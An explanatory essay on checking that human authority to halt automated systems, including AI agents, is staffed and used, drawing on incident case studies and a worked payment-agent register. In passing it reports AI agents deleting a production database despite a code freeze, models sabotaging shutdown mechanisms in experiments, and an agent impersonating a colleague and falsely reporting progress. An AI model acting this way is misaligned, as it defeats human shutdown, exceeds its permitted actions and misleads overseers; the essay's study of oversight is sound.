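# How organisations verify that human authority to halt automated systems is staffed and exercised

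## What halt authority is and why its absence goes unnoticed

Halt authority is the recognised right of a named person or post to stop an automated system without first asking permission. Organisations need it wherever software or machinery acts without a person approving each step, as in payment runs, chemical plants, fleets of warehouse robots and, more recently, AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks on their own. It differs from the stop mechanism, which is the technical means of halting the system. The mechanism can work even when nobody has the right to use it, perhaps because the only person who did has left the company. Such gaps are easy to miss because the system runs just as well when the post is empty.

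Suppose a company pays its suppliers through software that prepares each payment and waits for a clerk to release it. If the clerk falls ill and nobody covers, payments queue up, suppliers call within days, and someone discovers the absence. At a second company, the software sends each payment by itself while a clerk watches a screen and may stop the run if something looks wrong. If that clerk falls ill and nobody covers, the correct payments still go out on time, so no suppliers call. The post could stay empty until a corrupted file causes the software to pay every supplier twice, and even then the company would probably discover the error before it noticed that nobody had been watching.

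### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two such clerks by what each one causes. Engineers and lawyers usually speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", but Baum and Laux think these spatial terms obscure more than they explain. They define a person as in the loop of a process if no run of it can produce an effective output without that person's contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare the person to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output whenever nobody outside it steps in, but the person could step in to prevent, change or override the output or the process itself. They call this role corrective and compare the person to a switch. The clerk who releases payments has a constitutive role, or more plainly an approval role. The clerk who watches the screen has a corrective role, and halt authority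 belongs to this second kind.

At level 5 of an older scale of automation, the computer acts if the human approves; at level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. The scale treats this as one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux see a difference in kind. If nobody responds, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

The classification doesn't depend on how hard the person thinks. A compulsory sign-off is a gate even if the clerk signs four hundred times a day without reading. One person can also hold both roles. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver has to confirm each lane change, but the car navigates traffic on its own and the driver may overrule it. Anyone checking a role therefore has to ask whether a human is in the loop for each process, because the answer can differ within one system.

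Gates can also turn into switches without anybody redesigning the system. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report in The Decoder, covers a study by the AI company Anthropic of people using its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and more experienced users give it more autonomy. A user who does this may still be able to interrupt the agent, but it no longer stops when nobody is there to approve its actions, so the user's absence is easier to miss. That stop was never a very good signal, because it reveals a missing approver but not one who is present and has stopped reading, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

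### When a corrective role can act

Baum and Laux distinguish three roles by when the person acts. In a synchronous role, the person watches the system as it runs and can intervene at once, like a safety operator who follows warehouse robots on a dashboard. In an asynchronous role, the person reads the daily logs or carries out a weekly audit, and changes how the system behaves from then on. In an anticipatory role, the person sets limits beforehand. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct. A person can still adjust how sensitive the trigger is and at what distance it fires. This differs from ordinary design work because the person can look at how the car has behaved and revise the settings while it remains in service.

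Only the synchronous role can stop a particular output before it takes effect. It can still be slow, as when the payment software holds the day's payments overnight and the clerk can cancel some before they are sent in the morning. A clerk who reads the log on Friday can prevent double payments next week but cannot stop this week's. An organisation that bases its claim to halt authority on a weekly log review can therefore only stop an error from being repeated.

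### Why an empty post leaves no trace

The payment example generalises, and the argument is short enough to set out in steps.

1. A system with a corrective role produces its output by default, without any contribution from the overseer.
2. On an ordinary day an attentive overseer sees nothing wrong and does not intervene, so the default output goes out.
3. With the overseer absent, nobody intervenes, so the default output goes out.
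4. The output on an ordinary day is therefore the same in both cases, and so is the record of interventions, which is blank.
5. The cases come apart only when something happens that calls for a stop.

Baum and Laux make the same point about an overseer who watches and rightly does nothing. Such restraint "makes no causal difference to the token output", meaning the single decision at hand. They add that the watching still matters, because the overseer would have intervened if the output had been defective. That is true, but no one can verify it from logs of ordinary operation, because those logs record only what happened.

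The more reliable an automated system is, the longer a lapse in halt authority (a period in which the authority exists on paper but nobody is able and ready to use it) tends to go unnoticed. If events calling for a stop arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per month, the probability that a lapse of *t* months passes without one is e^(−λt). When such an event occurs once in two years on average, a six-month lapse has a 78 per cent chance of passing without one, and a year-long lapse has a 61 per cent chance. If the system needs stopping only once in ten years on average, the figure for the year-long lapse rises to 90 per cent. Real events tend to cluster, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the link between reliability and longer undetected lapses is fairly robust.

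Rotas, badge records and login times can help reveal an absent overseer, but they establish only that someone was in the building or that someone's password was in use. As Mitchell and colleagues put it, "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". Baum and Laux likewise define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared for the task and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene. A person who is logged in but asleep does not meet that definition, even if a diagram of the system shows them in the corrective position.

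Engineers have dealt with a similar difficulty in machinery. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, describes a common fail-safe design in which a process plant moves towards a safe state when it loses power or signal. A dead circuit therefore interrupts production, and people notice within minutes. An unfilled corrective role interrupts nothing unless someone deliberately designs the system that way.

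### Five conditions that must hold together

Perez also describes an accident at Davis station, near Boston. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. The hazard was in plain view and anyone present was entitled to press the button, but no particular rider was responsible for doing so. That may be why nobody pressed it, but the riders may also simply not have thought of the button. The transit authority afterwards ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, even though there was still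 no rider assigned to do so.

Either way, a button and a general permission were not enough to stop the system. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) say an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power covers several things that can fail separately, so when checking a halt arrangement it helps to divide these requirements slightly differently, into five questions.

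1. Does the stop mechanism work? Sterz and colleagues class a malfunctioning stop button as a "pseudo-option", something that only seems to let the person make a difference.
2. Does a named holder occupy the post at this hour, fit and willing to act? The post is staffed only if a competent holder is on duty or reachable, with working access, at every hour the system runs. Severe lack of sleep defeats this condition, and so does work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
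3. May the holder stop the system unasked? In American refineries, Perez notes, federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", while the employee best placed to see the danger may have only a right to refuse the work.
4. Will the holder know when to stop it? Perez gives the example of an AI assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step justifies a halt.
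5. Is there enough time? The time to halt runs from the start of the harmful event to the confirmed stop of all its effects that can be stopped. It has to be shorter than the consequence horizon, the time within which a stop must take effect to prevent unacceptable harm. An agent that sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations fails here, however good the button.

All five conditions must hold at once, so partial compliance is worth less than it looks. If each condition holds in 95 per cent of the hours that a system runs, all five hold together in somewhere between 75 and 95 per cent of those hours, depending on how far the failures overlap. A holder with a title and none of the rest is in one respect worse than no holder, because the organisation now has somebody to blame. Perez borrows the phrase "liability sponge" for such a person.

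There is some evidence about which condition tends to be missing. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 incidents of harm from AI systems, and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he analysed. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, and the harm was informational, economic or societal, the gap was mostly legal or institutional, in that somebody could have intervened but nobody had clear authority to. For physical harms and for agents, the technical capacity to stop the system was mostly missing. The exact shares should be treated with some caution because language models did the coding, and a database of harms will also under-count stops that came early enough to prevent the harm. Still, the pattern suggests that someone checking a trading agent should expect different gaps from someone checking a content filter.

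Even when all five hold, the person with the authority may not act. Pilots on an unstable approach to a runway have the controls, the training and a rule that requires them to break off the landing, but they do so in only about 3 per cent of cases, according to figures that Perez cites. Even a complete description of the arrangement therefore does not show whether people exercise the authority when events call for it.

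### Who holds the halt, and what it must not depend on

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) separates three jobs covered by the word "overseer" for AI systems that write, guard and test software. An operator approves or performs individual actions. A supervisor sets the bounds within which the system may act alone, monitors it, can veto or halt it in real time, and checks a sample of its actions afterwards. An accountable owner decides which actions may run unattended, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the outcome, and should be independent of the team that builds or runs the models. The operator has an approval role, while the supervisor has a corrective role in all three of Baum and Laux's timings.

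Ghanem places the authority for a last-resort halt mainly with the accountable owner. Setting up such a post needs care, because the owner is likely to be a senior person who is not watching anything at three in the morning. An organisation chart that names the owner shows who is responsible for the halt, but who can carry it out on a given night depends on the supervisors.

He argues that if one family of models writes, reviews and tests the code, those models share training data, tools and blind spots, so an attacker who corrupts what they share corrupts every check that runs on them. A halt from outside is then the only control that still works, and an organisation cannot replace it with more internal checks. The same reasoning applies without an attacker. If the payment clerk's stop button is part of the payment software, a crash that sends the software into a loop may also disable the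 button, but a block that the bank places on the account will still work.

Experience with AI agents supports the same conclusion. Ghanem describes a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live production database despite an explicit code freeze. The vendor then separated the agent from production data rather than wording the instruction more firmly. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, even under explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Perez grants that such tests are stylised and do not show how common the behaviour is in use. Even so, a person can halt a model by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces, because it acts only through ordinary software that executes its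 output.

A stop that is separate from the system it halts can still fail. Attackers wrote malware, later known as Triton, to reprogram the safety controllers meant to bring a Saudi petrochemical plant to a safe state. Investigators found it in 2017 only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A separate stop can stop working without anyone noticing, just as an operator's post can go unstaffed unnoticed, which is one reason Ghanem counts a tested halt among his indicators of effective oversight.

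### Stops that no person triggers

Many writers would say that this focus on the human holder is misplaced. Perez argues that a stop need not run through a person at all, that the human is often the weakest link, and that the safest design is sometimes a machine that halts itself and only then summons someone. Certified flight-control systems already override the crew in some situations. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that effective oversight is difficult when agents act at superhuman speed and scale, and that emergency kill switches may not be effective against them. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer with only a split second to override may not manage to press the button, and would then lack the causal power they had on paper.

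The objection about speed is right, and Ghanem concedes it. A defence against an attack that unfolds in seconds cannot wait for approval, and where an organisation insists on approval anyway, he expects people to remove the step as a bottleneck. His solution is for an accountable person to authorise an "envelope" in advance. This is a class of actions that the machine may take at full speed within stated bounds, provided the organisation can undo them quickly enough for mistakes to be tolerable. Other actions need a person's approval or are unavailable to the machine. The payment company could let software freeze all outgoing transfers whenever the total in ten minutes passes a set figure. A wrongful freeze would delay some payments, which is tolerable. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt may itself cause the release it was meant to prevent, so an automatic halt could be a bad idea there.

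Ghanem also accepts that an independent automatic watchdog can trigger the last-resort halt. He insists only that a person must answer for relying on the watchdog, for the thresholds at which it fires and for the response to its reports. His reason is that present governance instruments assign responsibility to people, though he admits that a jurisdiction could choose otherwise. A more practical reason, which does not depend on the law, is that the watchdog will keep running on its old settings after the company has tripled in size unless somebody judges whether ten minutes and a given sum are still right.

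Automating the trigger shortens the time to halt, often decisively, but someone must still correct the trigger's settings in advance, and that role has the same weakness as the clerk's. If the owner of the payment freeze moves to another department, the threshold stays at its old figure. As the business grows, the freeze starts to trip twice a week, until an irritated engineer disables it and payments go out on time without it.

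## How the role lapses: documented cases

Official investigators have reconstructed lapses involving a nuclear plant, a test car, a power grid, an oil pipeline and an escalator. In each case, a stop was available but the people who could have used it did not. The cases differ in which of the five conditions failed, which matters when choosing a check because a surprise visit that catches a sleeping operator will not reveal a broken alarm. All but the nuclear plant case came to light through an accident. They are therefore a poor guide to how common lapses are, since most lapses that ended before anything went wrong would have left no record.

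### Asleep in the post: Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station in Pennsylvania had two working reactors, which licensed operators ran in shifts from a shared control room. These operators would also have to shut down a reactor by hand if that became necessary. On 24 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received information that some of the operators had been sleeping on duty. A week later, with one reactor already down for refuelling, it ordered the other to be shut down within 36 hours.

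The NRC reported the initial findings in *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), which it sent to every other US reactor. For at least five months, one or more of the control-room staff, including supervisors, had periodically slept or otherwise neglected their duties, particularly on the 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, told the commissioners that operators had at times left the control room area unattended and had sometimes played video games. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*, an NRC official told a hearing in April 1987 that the shift superintendent and three of the shift's four operators had once been asleep at the same time. A rota for those months would still have shown licensed staff assigned to every hour.

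NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) describes a warning nearly two years earlier. On 10 June 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator on duty who was apparently asleep, with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator later claimed that he had been pretending to be asleep to trick the inspector. The agency held a conference about him and the company took personnel action, but neither seems to have taken the matter further. Treating the sighting as an isolated case was probably a mistake. An inspector who visits only occasionally is unlikely to see an operator asleep if sleeping is rare, so a single sighting should have prompted more night visits. In June 1986 the agency also fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors and complained of a complacent attitude among the operations staff.

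Nobody inside the plant reported the practice because the people whose job was to report it were taking part. Shift superintendents, the most senior licensed staff on each shift, joined in and let others do the same. The company's quality assurance programme, which was supposed to be independent, also missed the problem. In a list of management failures, the NRC described that group as fragmented and said the company discouraged it from identifying problems with management. The NRC concluded that every level of plant management either knew or should have known, without settling which. The difference matters when choosing a check, because a night visit will inform managers who do not know, but if they know and tolerate the practice, the visitor has to report to somebody above them.

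The NRC's presence on the site was not enough either. One of its directors told Maryland's members of Congress in February 1988 that it had three full-time resident inspectors at Peach Bottom, while most sites with two reactors had two. *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (Gutierrez, 1987) records a report that an operator twice had to wake an NRC inspector on a back shift. The story had passed through three people before it reached Gutierrez, so it is only an allegation.

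Frequent unannounced visits in the early hours of the morning, by someone outside the shift's chain of command, would have found the lapse sooner. The June 1985 visit was roughly this kind of check, and it found the lapse.

The lapse caused no accident, but the company reported $58 million in shutdown costs for 1987 alone. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported that the NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million, then a record, and penalties of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 present or former operators. The NRC did not let the plant restart until two years after the shutdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. In February 2008 the NRC issued a finding against a later owner, Exelon, over a similar problem at the same site, this time with inattentive security officers. The Union of Concerned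 Scientists, a campaign group, recalls that episode in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

### Awake but looking elsewhere: Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's own automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

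One Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and the system, with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The design depended on her to take over in an emergency, which she could do at any moment by steering, braking or pushing down a red knob. When the software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it delayed braking for one second, partly because Uber's engineers feared false alarms, and it didn't alert the operator when the delay began. The car's sensors picked up the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software detected the emergency only at 1.2 seconds, and the first audible warning came at 0.2 seconds. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking because of possible radar interference. In Volvo's later simulations, its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

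The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. NTSB investigators analysed the in-cabin video and found that she had looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest downward look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened about 23 minutes later. She looked down again six seconds before impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, enough to prevent the crash.

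Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other logged events on a laptop in the passenger seat. In September and October the company gave both jobs to the driver, because a new tablet had made logging simpler and having one person per car let it run more cars. The second person had never formally held halt authority, but NTSB investigators counted the change as the loss of a safeguard. A colleague in the next seat might have noticed the hazard, and would have constantly reminded the driver of her job and probably deterred her from streaming a show for 39 minutes.

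Every Uber test car had an inward-facing camera that could have shown whether operators were paying attention, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the video. The company described its spot-checks as infrequent and said they usually followed a report of a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. It kept records only when a check found a problem, so it could not say how many checks it had made, and the 18 cases do not show how common violations were. Nobody seems to have reviewed any video of this operator before the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. No peer had reported her, and she had earned a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

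The missing check would have taken very little effort. If her earlier drives resembled the last one, ten random frames from while the car was moving would have had a 98 per cent chance of including at least one downward look. One such frame would not have shown inattention, since operators also had to use the tablet, but three or four would have been reason to watch the whole recording. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and fitted a camera system that sounds a chime and sends the supervisor a report when the driver looks away for several seconds. An outside review it commissioned recommended periodic unannounced checks.

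NTSB investigators called the operator's long look down deliberate and named her failure to monitor as the probable cause of the crash. They also described prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency" and faulted Uber for having no effective countermeasure. Misconduct and complacency are compatible explanations, since Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times and an operator who seriously expected the car to fail would probably not have started watching a show. The Union of Concerned Scientists likewise describes the sleeping at Peach Bottom as a deliberate practice that management tolerated, rather than accidental dozing. In both places people had apparently come to expect that nothing would go wrong.

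### What experiments show about watching

Psychologists distinguish two easily confused effects. The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection the longer a person keeps watch, with or without automation. Automation complacency is a decline in checking when a person watches a system that is almost always right.

Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) is the classic demonstration of the vigilance decrement. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank dial one step each second. About twelve times in each half-hour it jumped two steps, and they had to report it. They missed roughly 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second, after which performance fell only slightly further. Most of the loss came within the first hour, which suggests that a rota with two-hour watches does not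 avoid it.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on complacency. NTSB investigators cite it in the Tempe report without giving its figures. In a flight simulation, volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored a set of gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers were supposed to catch any faults it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for one group and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for the other. The first group caught about 33 per cent of the missed faults, and the second about 82 per cent. When volunteers had only the gauges to watch, the complacency effect largely disappeared.

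That last result qualifies the broad claim, which the NTSB also makes, that people are very poor at monitoring automation. They are poor at it when they have something else to do. This is why Uber's decision to merge the two jobs mattered, although the competing task on the night of the crash was one the operator had brought with her. The first result implies that people learn to stop checking a system that fails at a steady, predictable rate, which is the kind of system most organisations would consider good.

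Rarity alone makes people more likely to miss what they are looking for. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), asked people to look for a target object in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners do. When half the images contained a target, people missed about 7 per cent of the targets. When one image in a hundred did, they missed about 30 per cent. Events that require someone to halt an automated system are usually much rarer than that. The laboratory sessions were short and had little at stake, and trained staff who fear an accident may do better. Still, researchers have found complacency in air traffic control and in aviation accidents, and there is little dispute that people miss more when targets are rare.

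None of these experiments lasted longer than a few hours, while the lapse at Peach Bottom lasted at least five months. Fading attention can explain why one person misses one event, but a lapse can last that long only if nobody checks whether the person on watch is paying attention. The lack of checking is also what an organisation can most easily change.

### People who supervise AI agents

Research on people who supervise AI agents is recent and mostly lacks figures of this kind. Mitchell and colleagues connect it with the older literature through what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when intervention matters most. They cite work by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced software developers who oversee coding agents. The developers assumed that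 an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became distant from the code they were supposed to review and struggled to fix even simple problems. Other developers complain in published self-reports that the work is stultifying.

Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment, and much of the evidence they cite on agents is early or self-reported. Their claim that oversight wears down the overseer is plausible given the older work, but it is too early to quantify the effect. The volume of material does seem new. A gauge shows one value, while an agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can read them, and some of the explanations misdescribe what the agent did. The proposed remedies include rotating overseers, training them to recognise their own fatigue and giving them enough hands-on work to keep their skills.

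Some evidence suggests that an attentive human supervisor would often have had time to notice an error and intervene before an automated system failed. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied the complete logs of 95 failed runs by systems in which several AI agents work together. The original error typically entered about a fifth of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was about two-thirds of the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. However, a language model annotated the logs, the runs were already known to have failed, and contrary evidence is much easier to spot in hindsight.

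Their running example shows why having time to intervene may not be enough. An agent needed to use the company's chat system to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a file was. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. A supervisor who glanced only at the latest status line during that time would have seen no reason to intervene.

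### Attending to a dead display: August 2003

Someone with the authority to halt a system can be alert and still fail completely if information stops reaching them. On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The official account, the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2004), places the early stages in Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy.

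FirstEnergy's control-room operators could relieve overloaded lines by load shedding, a partial halt that cuts power to some districts to save the rest. They relied on software that raised an alarm whenever a line or a piece of equipment went out of limits. Shortly after 2:14 p.m. the software stopped working, but the operators' screens did not show the failure, and they took the absence of alarms to mean that the network was healthy. Three major transmission lines failed between 3:05 and 3:42. The operators realised that something was badly wrong with their computers at about 3:42, nearly an hour and a half after the last valid alarm. Shortly after 4:05 a fourth line failed and the collapse spread beyond Ohio. The Task Force judged that shedding 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before then could have prevented the wider blackout.

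A neighbouring utility telephoned FirstEnergy's operators at about 2:32 to ask about a line that had briefly tripped, but they discounted the report because they had no alarm for it. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew by 2:54 that both the main server and its backup had failed. They restarted the main server and considered the job finished at about 3:08, but alarms were still not coming through, and the staff had not asked the operators about them. The regional coordinator's staff should have provided a second check, but an engineer there had switched off the automatic trigger for a program that estimates the state of the network. He had done so to fix a fault, then forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

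A visitor to FirstEnergy's control room that afternoon would have found competent people at their desks, paying attention, even though their alarm system had failed. A test alarm at fixed intervals is a more useful check, because operators know within minutes if one fails to appear. The Task Force found that FirstEnergy had no procedures for keeping operators aware of whether their monitoring tools worked or for testing those tools properly after a repair. A quiet alarm screen, like a blank record of interventions, looks the same whether all is well or the system behind it has failed. Operators might also have caught the failure an hour earlier if they had been told to treat outside calls as evidence about whether their own screens were working.

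### Informed but not stopping: Line 6B

The staff who ran Enbridge's Line 6B, an oil pipeline through Michigan, had working alarms and a rule for when to shut it down. The pipe broke near Marshall just before six in the evening on 25 July 2010, while control room staff in Edmonton, Canada, were carrying out a planned shutdown. The NTSB published its investigation as *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

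Enbridge's rules required operators to shut a line down, or leave it shut, if they could not explain an abnormal reading within ten minutes. The company had adopted the limit after a large spill in Minnesota in 1991. When Line 6B broke and leak alarms sounded, staff attributed them to column separation, a pocket of vapour in the pipe that, like a leak, can make pressure drop and volumes fail to add up. They restarted the line twice the next morning, for about an hour from just after 4:00 and for about half an hour from 7:20. The alarms came back each time, and staff kept pumping well past the ten-minute limit. More than 17 hours after the break, a worker from a local gas utility phoned to report oil on the ground. Residents had been calling the emergency services about a smell since the previous evening.

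The NTSB estimated that about 843,000 gallons escaped, 81 per cent of it during the two restarts. If the crew had left the line off overnight, the spill would have been about 160,000 gallons. Halt authority therefore has to cover the decision to keep a system stopped, which is easy to overlook because restarting feels routine.

NTSB investigators blamed a culture in which staff had become used to departing from procedures. That seems right, but the rule itself might have failed even with a more obedient crew. It required a stop only when staff had no explanation for a reading. Column separation counted as an explanation, and the rule didn't require the explanation to be correct. Each new theory effectively gave the staff more time before they had to stop. A stricter rule would keep the line off until somebody had positive evidence that it was intact, for instance from a person on the ground.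 Enbridge would then have had more false stops, since column separation does happen, and the wish to avoid them is presumably why the staff kept looking for reasons to carry on.

A pipeline company can check for this failure with records it already has. Someone outside the control room compares the time each leak alarm began over the past year with the time the pumps stopped. If pumping regularly continued for more than ten minutes after an alarm began, staff were not following the ten-minute limit in practice, even if they could recite it. Such a review might have found the habit at Enbridge months before the spill, if the habit was as settled as the NTSB's account suggests.

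### Everyone may stop it and nobody does: Davis station

The escalator accident at Davis station differs from the other cases here because nobody held the role. Perez, drawing on press reports, gives details that make simple indifference a less likely explanation. Most of the people who went by were on a staircase beside the escalator. Two of them briefly pulled at the trapped man, then moved on. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes, and a transit employee stopped the escalator very soon afterwards. Nearly all the delay was therefore the time it took for word to reach somebody with a duty to respond.

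Perez also cites Philpot and colleagues, who studied camera footage of public conflicts in several countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten cases. An accident before dawn differs from a street fight, but the finding counts against the idea that passers-by generally do nothing. Some riders may have hesitated to press the button, and caution is reasonable because a sudden stop can itself injure people standing on the steps.

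Surveillance cameras recorded the incident, as Uber's did. An employee assigned to watch the feed when the station opened could have seen the man within a minute or two. Someone could have exposed the gap beforehand by asking who, by name, would stop the escalator if a person fell on it at five the next morning. "Anybody" would be a reasonable answer only if someone on duty was responsible for stopping it when nobody else did.

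### Failure types, warning signs and checks

In four of the five cases, a recording, a log or an email contained evidence of the lapse before the harm was complete. At Peach Bottom, anyone who walked in at three in the morning could have seen the lapse.

| How the role failed | Case and length of lapse | Warning sign | Check that would have found it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder in the post but asleep, with supervisors joining in | Peach Bottom, at least five months to March 1987 | One sleeper seen on a chance visit; a run of careless errors | Repeated unannounced night visits by someone who reports outside the plant's chain of command |
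| Holder awake but occupied with something else | Tempe, 39 minutes on the last drive; about five months with a single operator and little review | Video reviewed only after complaints; no count of reviews | Random samples of the in-cabin video, with a record of every sample, including those that find nothing |
| Holder attending, but the alarms are dead | FirstEnergy, nearly an hour and a half in August 2003 | An unusually quiet screen while outsiders telephone about trouble | A test alarm at fixed intervals; operators confirm that alarms work after every repair |
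| Holder informed, but explains the alarm away | Line 6B, more than 17 hours in July 2010 | Alarms that recur after each restart; a time limit that staff treat as flexible | Comparison of alarm times with stop times for every alarm over a year |
| Everyone may stop the system and nobody has the duty | Davis station, more than twenty minutes in February 2026 | No name for a given hour when someone asks who would press the button | A staged call at a quiet hour, timed until a person on duty reaches the button |

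## Who may stop what: writing the authority down

An authority register is a written list of who may stop each automated system an organisation runs. For every system, it records the points at which people can stop it, the post that may use each one, the deputy, the hours they cover, the events that call for a stop, and who may start the system again. A duty rota then names the person filling each post on each shift. The organisation needs both because names go out of date when people leave, and a new colleague with only a list of posts wouldn't know whom to ring at 3 a.m.

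The listed triggers should oblige the holder to stop the system, but the holder should also be free to stop it for other reasons, because nobody can foresee every failure. Where possible, someone else should decide whether to restart it. At Enbridge, the control room staff who had explained the alarms away also restarted the pipeline.

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes that three parties be able to pause algorithms that run city systems such as traffic signals and power distribution. A duty engineer may pause an algorithm for up to four hours if there is an immediate safety risk. A municipal controller may pause it for up to 72 hours if measures of fairness, accessibility or service cross agreed thresholds, and a civic board may pause it for up to 30 days if the harm persists. Each pause switches the system to a fallback that engineers have already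 tested, such as fixed-time signals with a pedestrian phase in every cycle. Mushkani tested the scheme only in simulations with synthetic data, which cannot show whether an engineer would use the power.

The fallback state and the time limit are worth adding to a register, but the organisation should choose carefully what happens when the time runs out. If the system restarts by itself after four hours, a reviewer who fails to turn up has in effect approved the restart. It is safer to keep the system stopped and call in someone more senior.

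### A worked entry: agents that pay suppliers

In this invented example, a firm uses AI agents to read suppliers' invoices, match them to orders and issue payments day and night. Each payment waits in a queue for thirty minutes before the software sends it to the bank. The bank settles ordinary transfers the next morning, and the firm can cancel them until midnight. Instant transfers reach the supplier within seconds. The firm's entry might look like this.

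| Stop point | What it stops | Holder, hours and deputy | Triggers | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on the payment queue | No more payments leave the firm, though the agents go on preparing them | Payments supervisor, weekdays 7 a.m. to 7 p.m.; IT duty engineer at all other hours; deputy: on-call finance manager | Two payments for one invoice; more than €200,000 sent in ten minutes; a supplier or the bank reports a payment that staff cannot match to an order | Financial controller |
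| Pause on the agents | The agents stop preparing payments and editing supplier records; the queue still sends what it holds | Same as for the queue | New bank details for more than three suppliers in an hour; any action outside the agents' task | Financial controller |
| Block at the bank | The bank refuses new instructions from the agents, even if the firm's own software has failed | Same as for the queue, by telephone | Nobody can confirm within five minutes that the hold has worked | Financial controller and treasurer together |
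| Cancellation of ordinary transfers sent but not settled | The money stays in the firm's account if the request arrives before midnight | Same as for the queue, by telephone | Any suspected wrong payment at the bank | No restart; staff reissue correct payments one by one |
| Recovery of settled payments | Nothing, since the money has gone; staff ask the bank to request its return, or ask the supplier for a refund | Head of accounts payable, weekdays 9 a.m. to 5 p.m.; on-call finance manager at other times; deputy: treasurer | Any wrong payment that has settled | Not applicable |

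If the holder pauses the agents first, the queue keeps running and up to thirty minutes' worth of payments still go out. The holder should therefore hold the queue, then pause the agents, then send the bank a list of transfers to cancel. Perez makes the general point that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and that a clean stop has to close each of them. The time to halt in this firm runs until the bank confirms the cancellations. An instant transfer cannot be stopped once it leaves the queue, so the firm might sensibly forbid its agents to use instant transfers for large sums.

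If the hold takes effect while the software is sending a payment, the bank may have the payment while the firm's ledger still lists it as unsent. A controller who releases the queue without checking would then pay the supplier twice. The entry should require the controller to compare the queue with the bank's records before restarting, and to write down the reasons for restarting.

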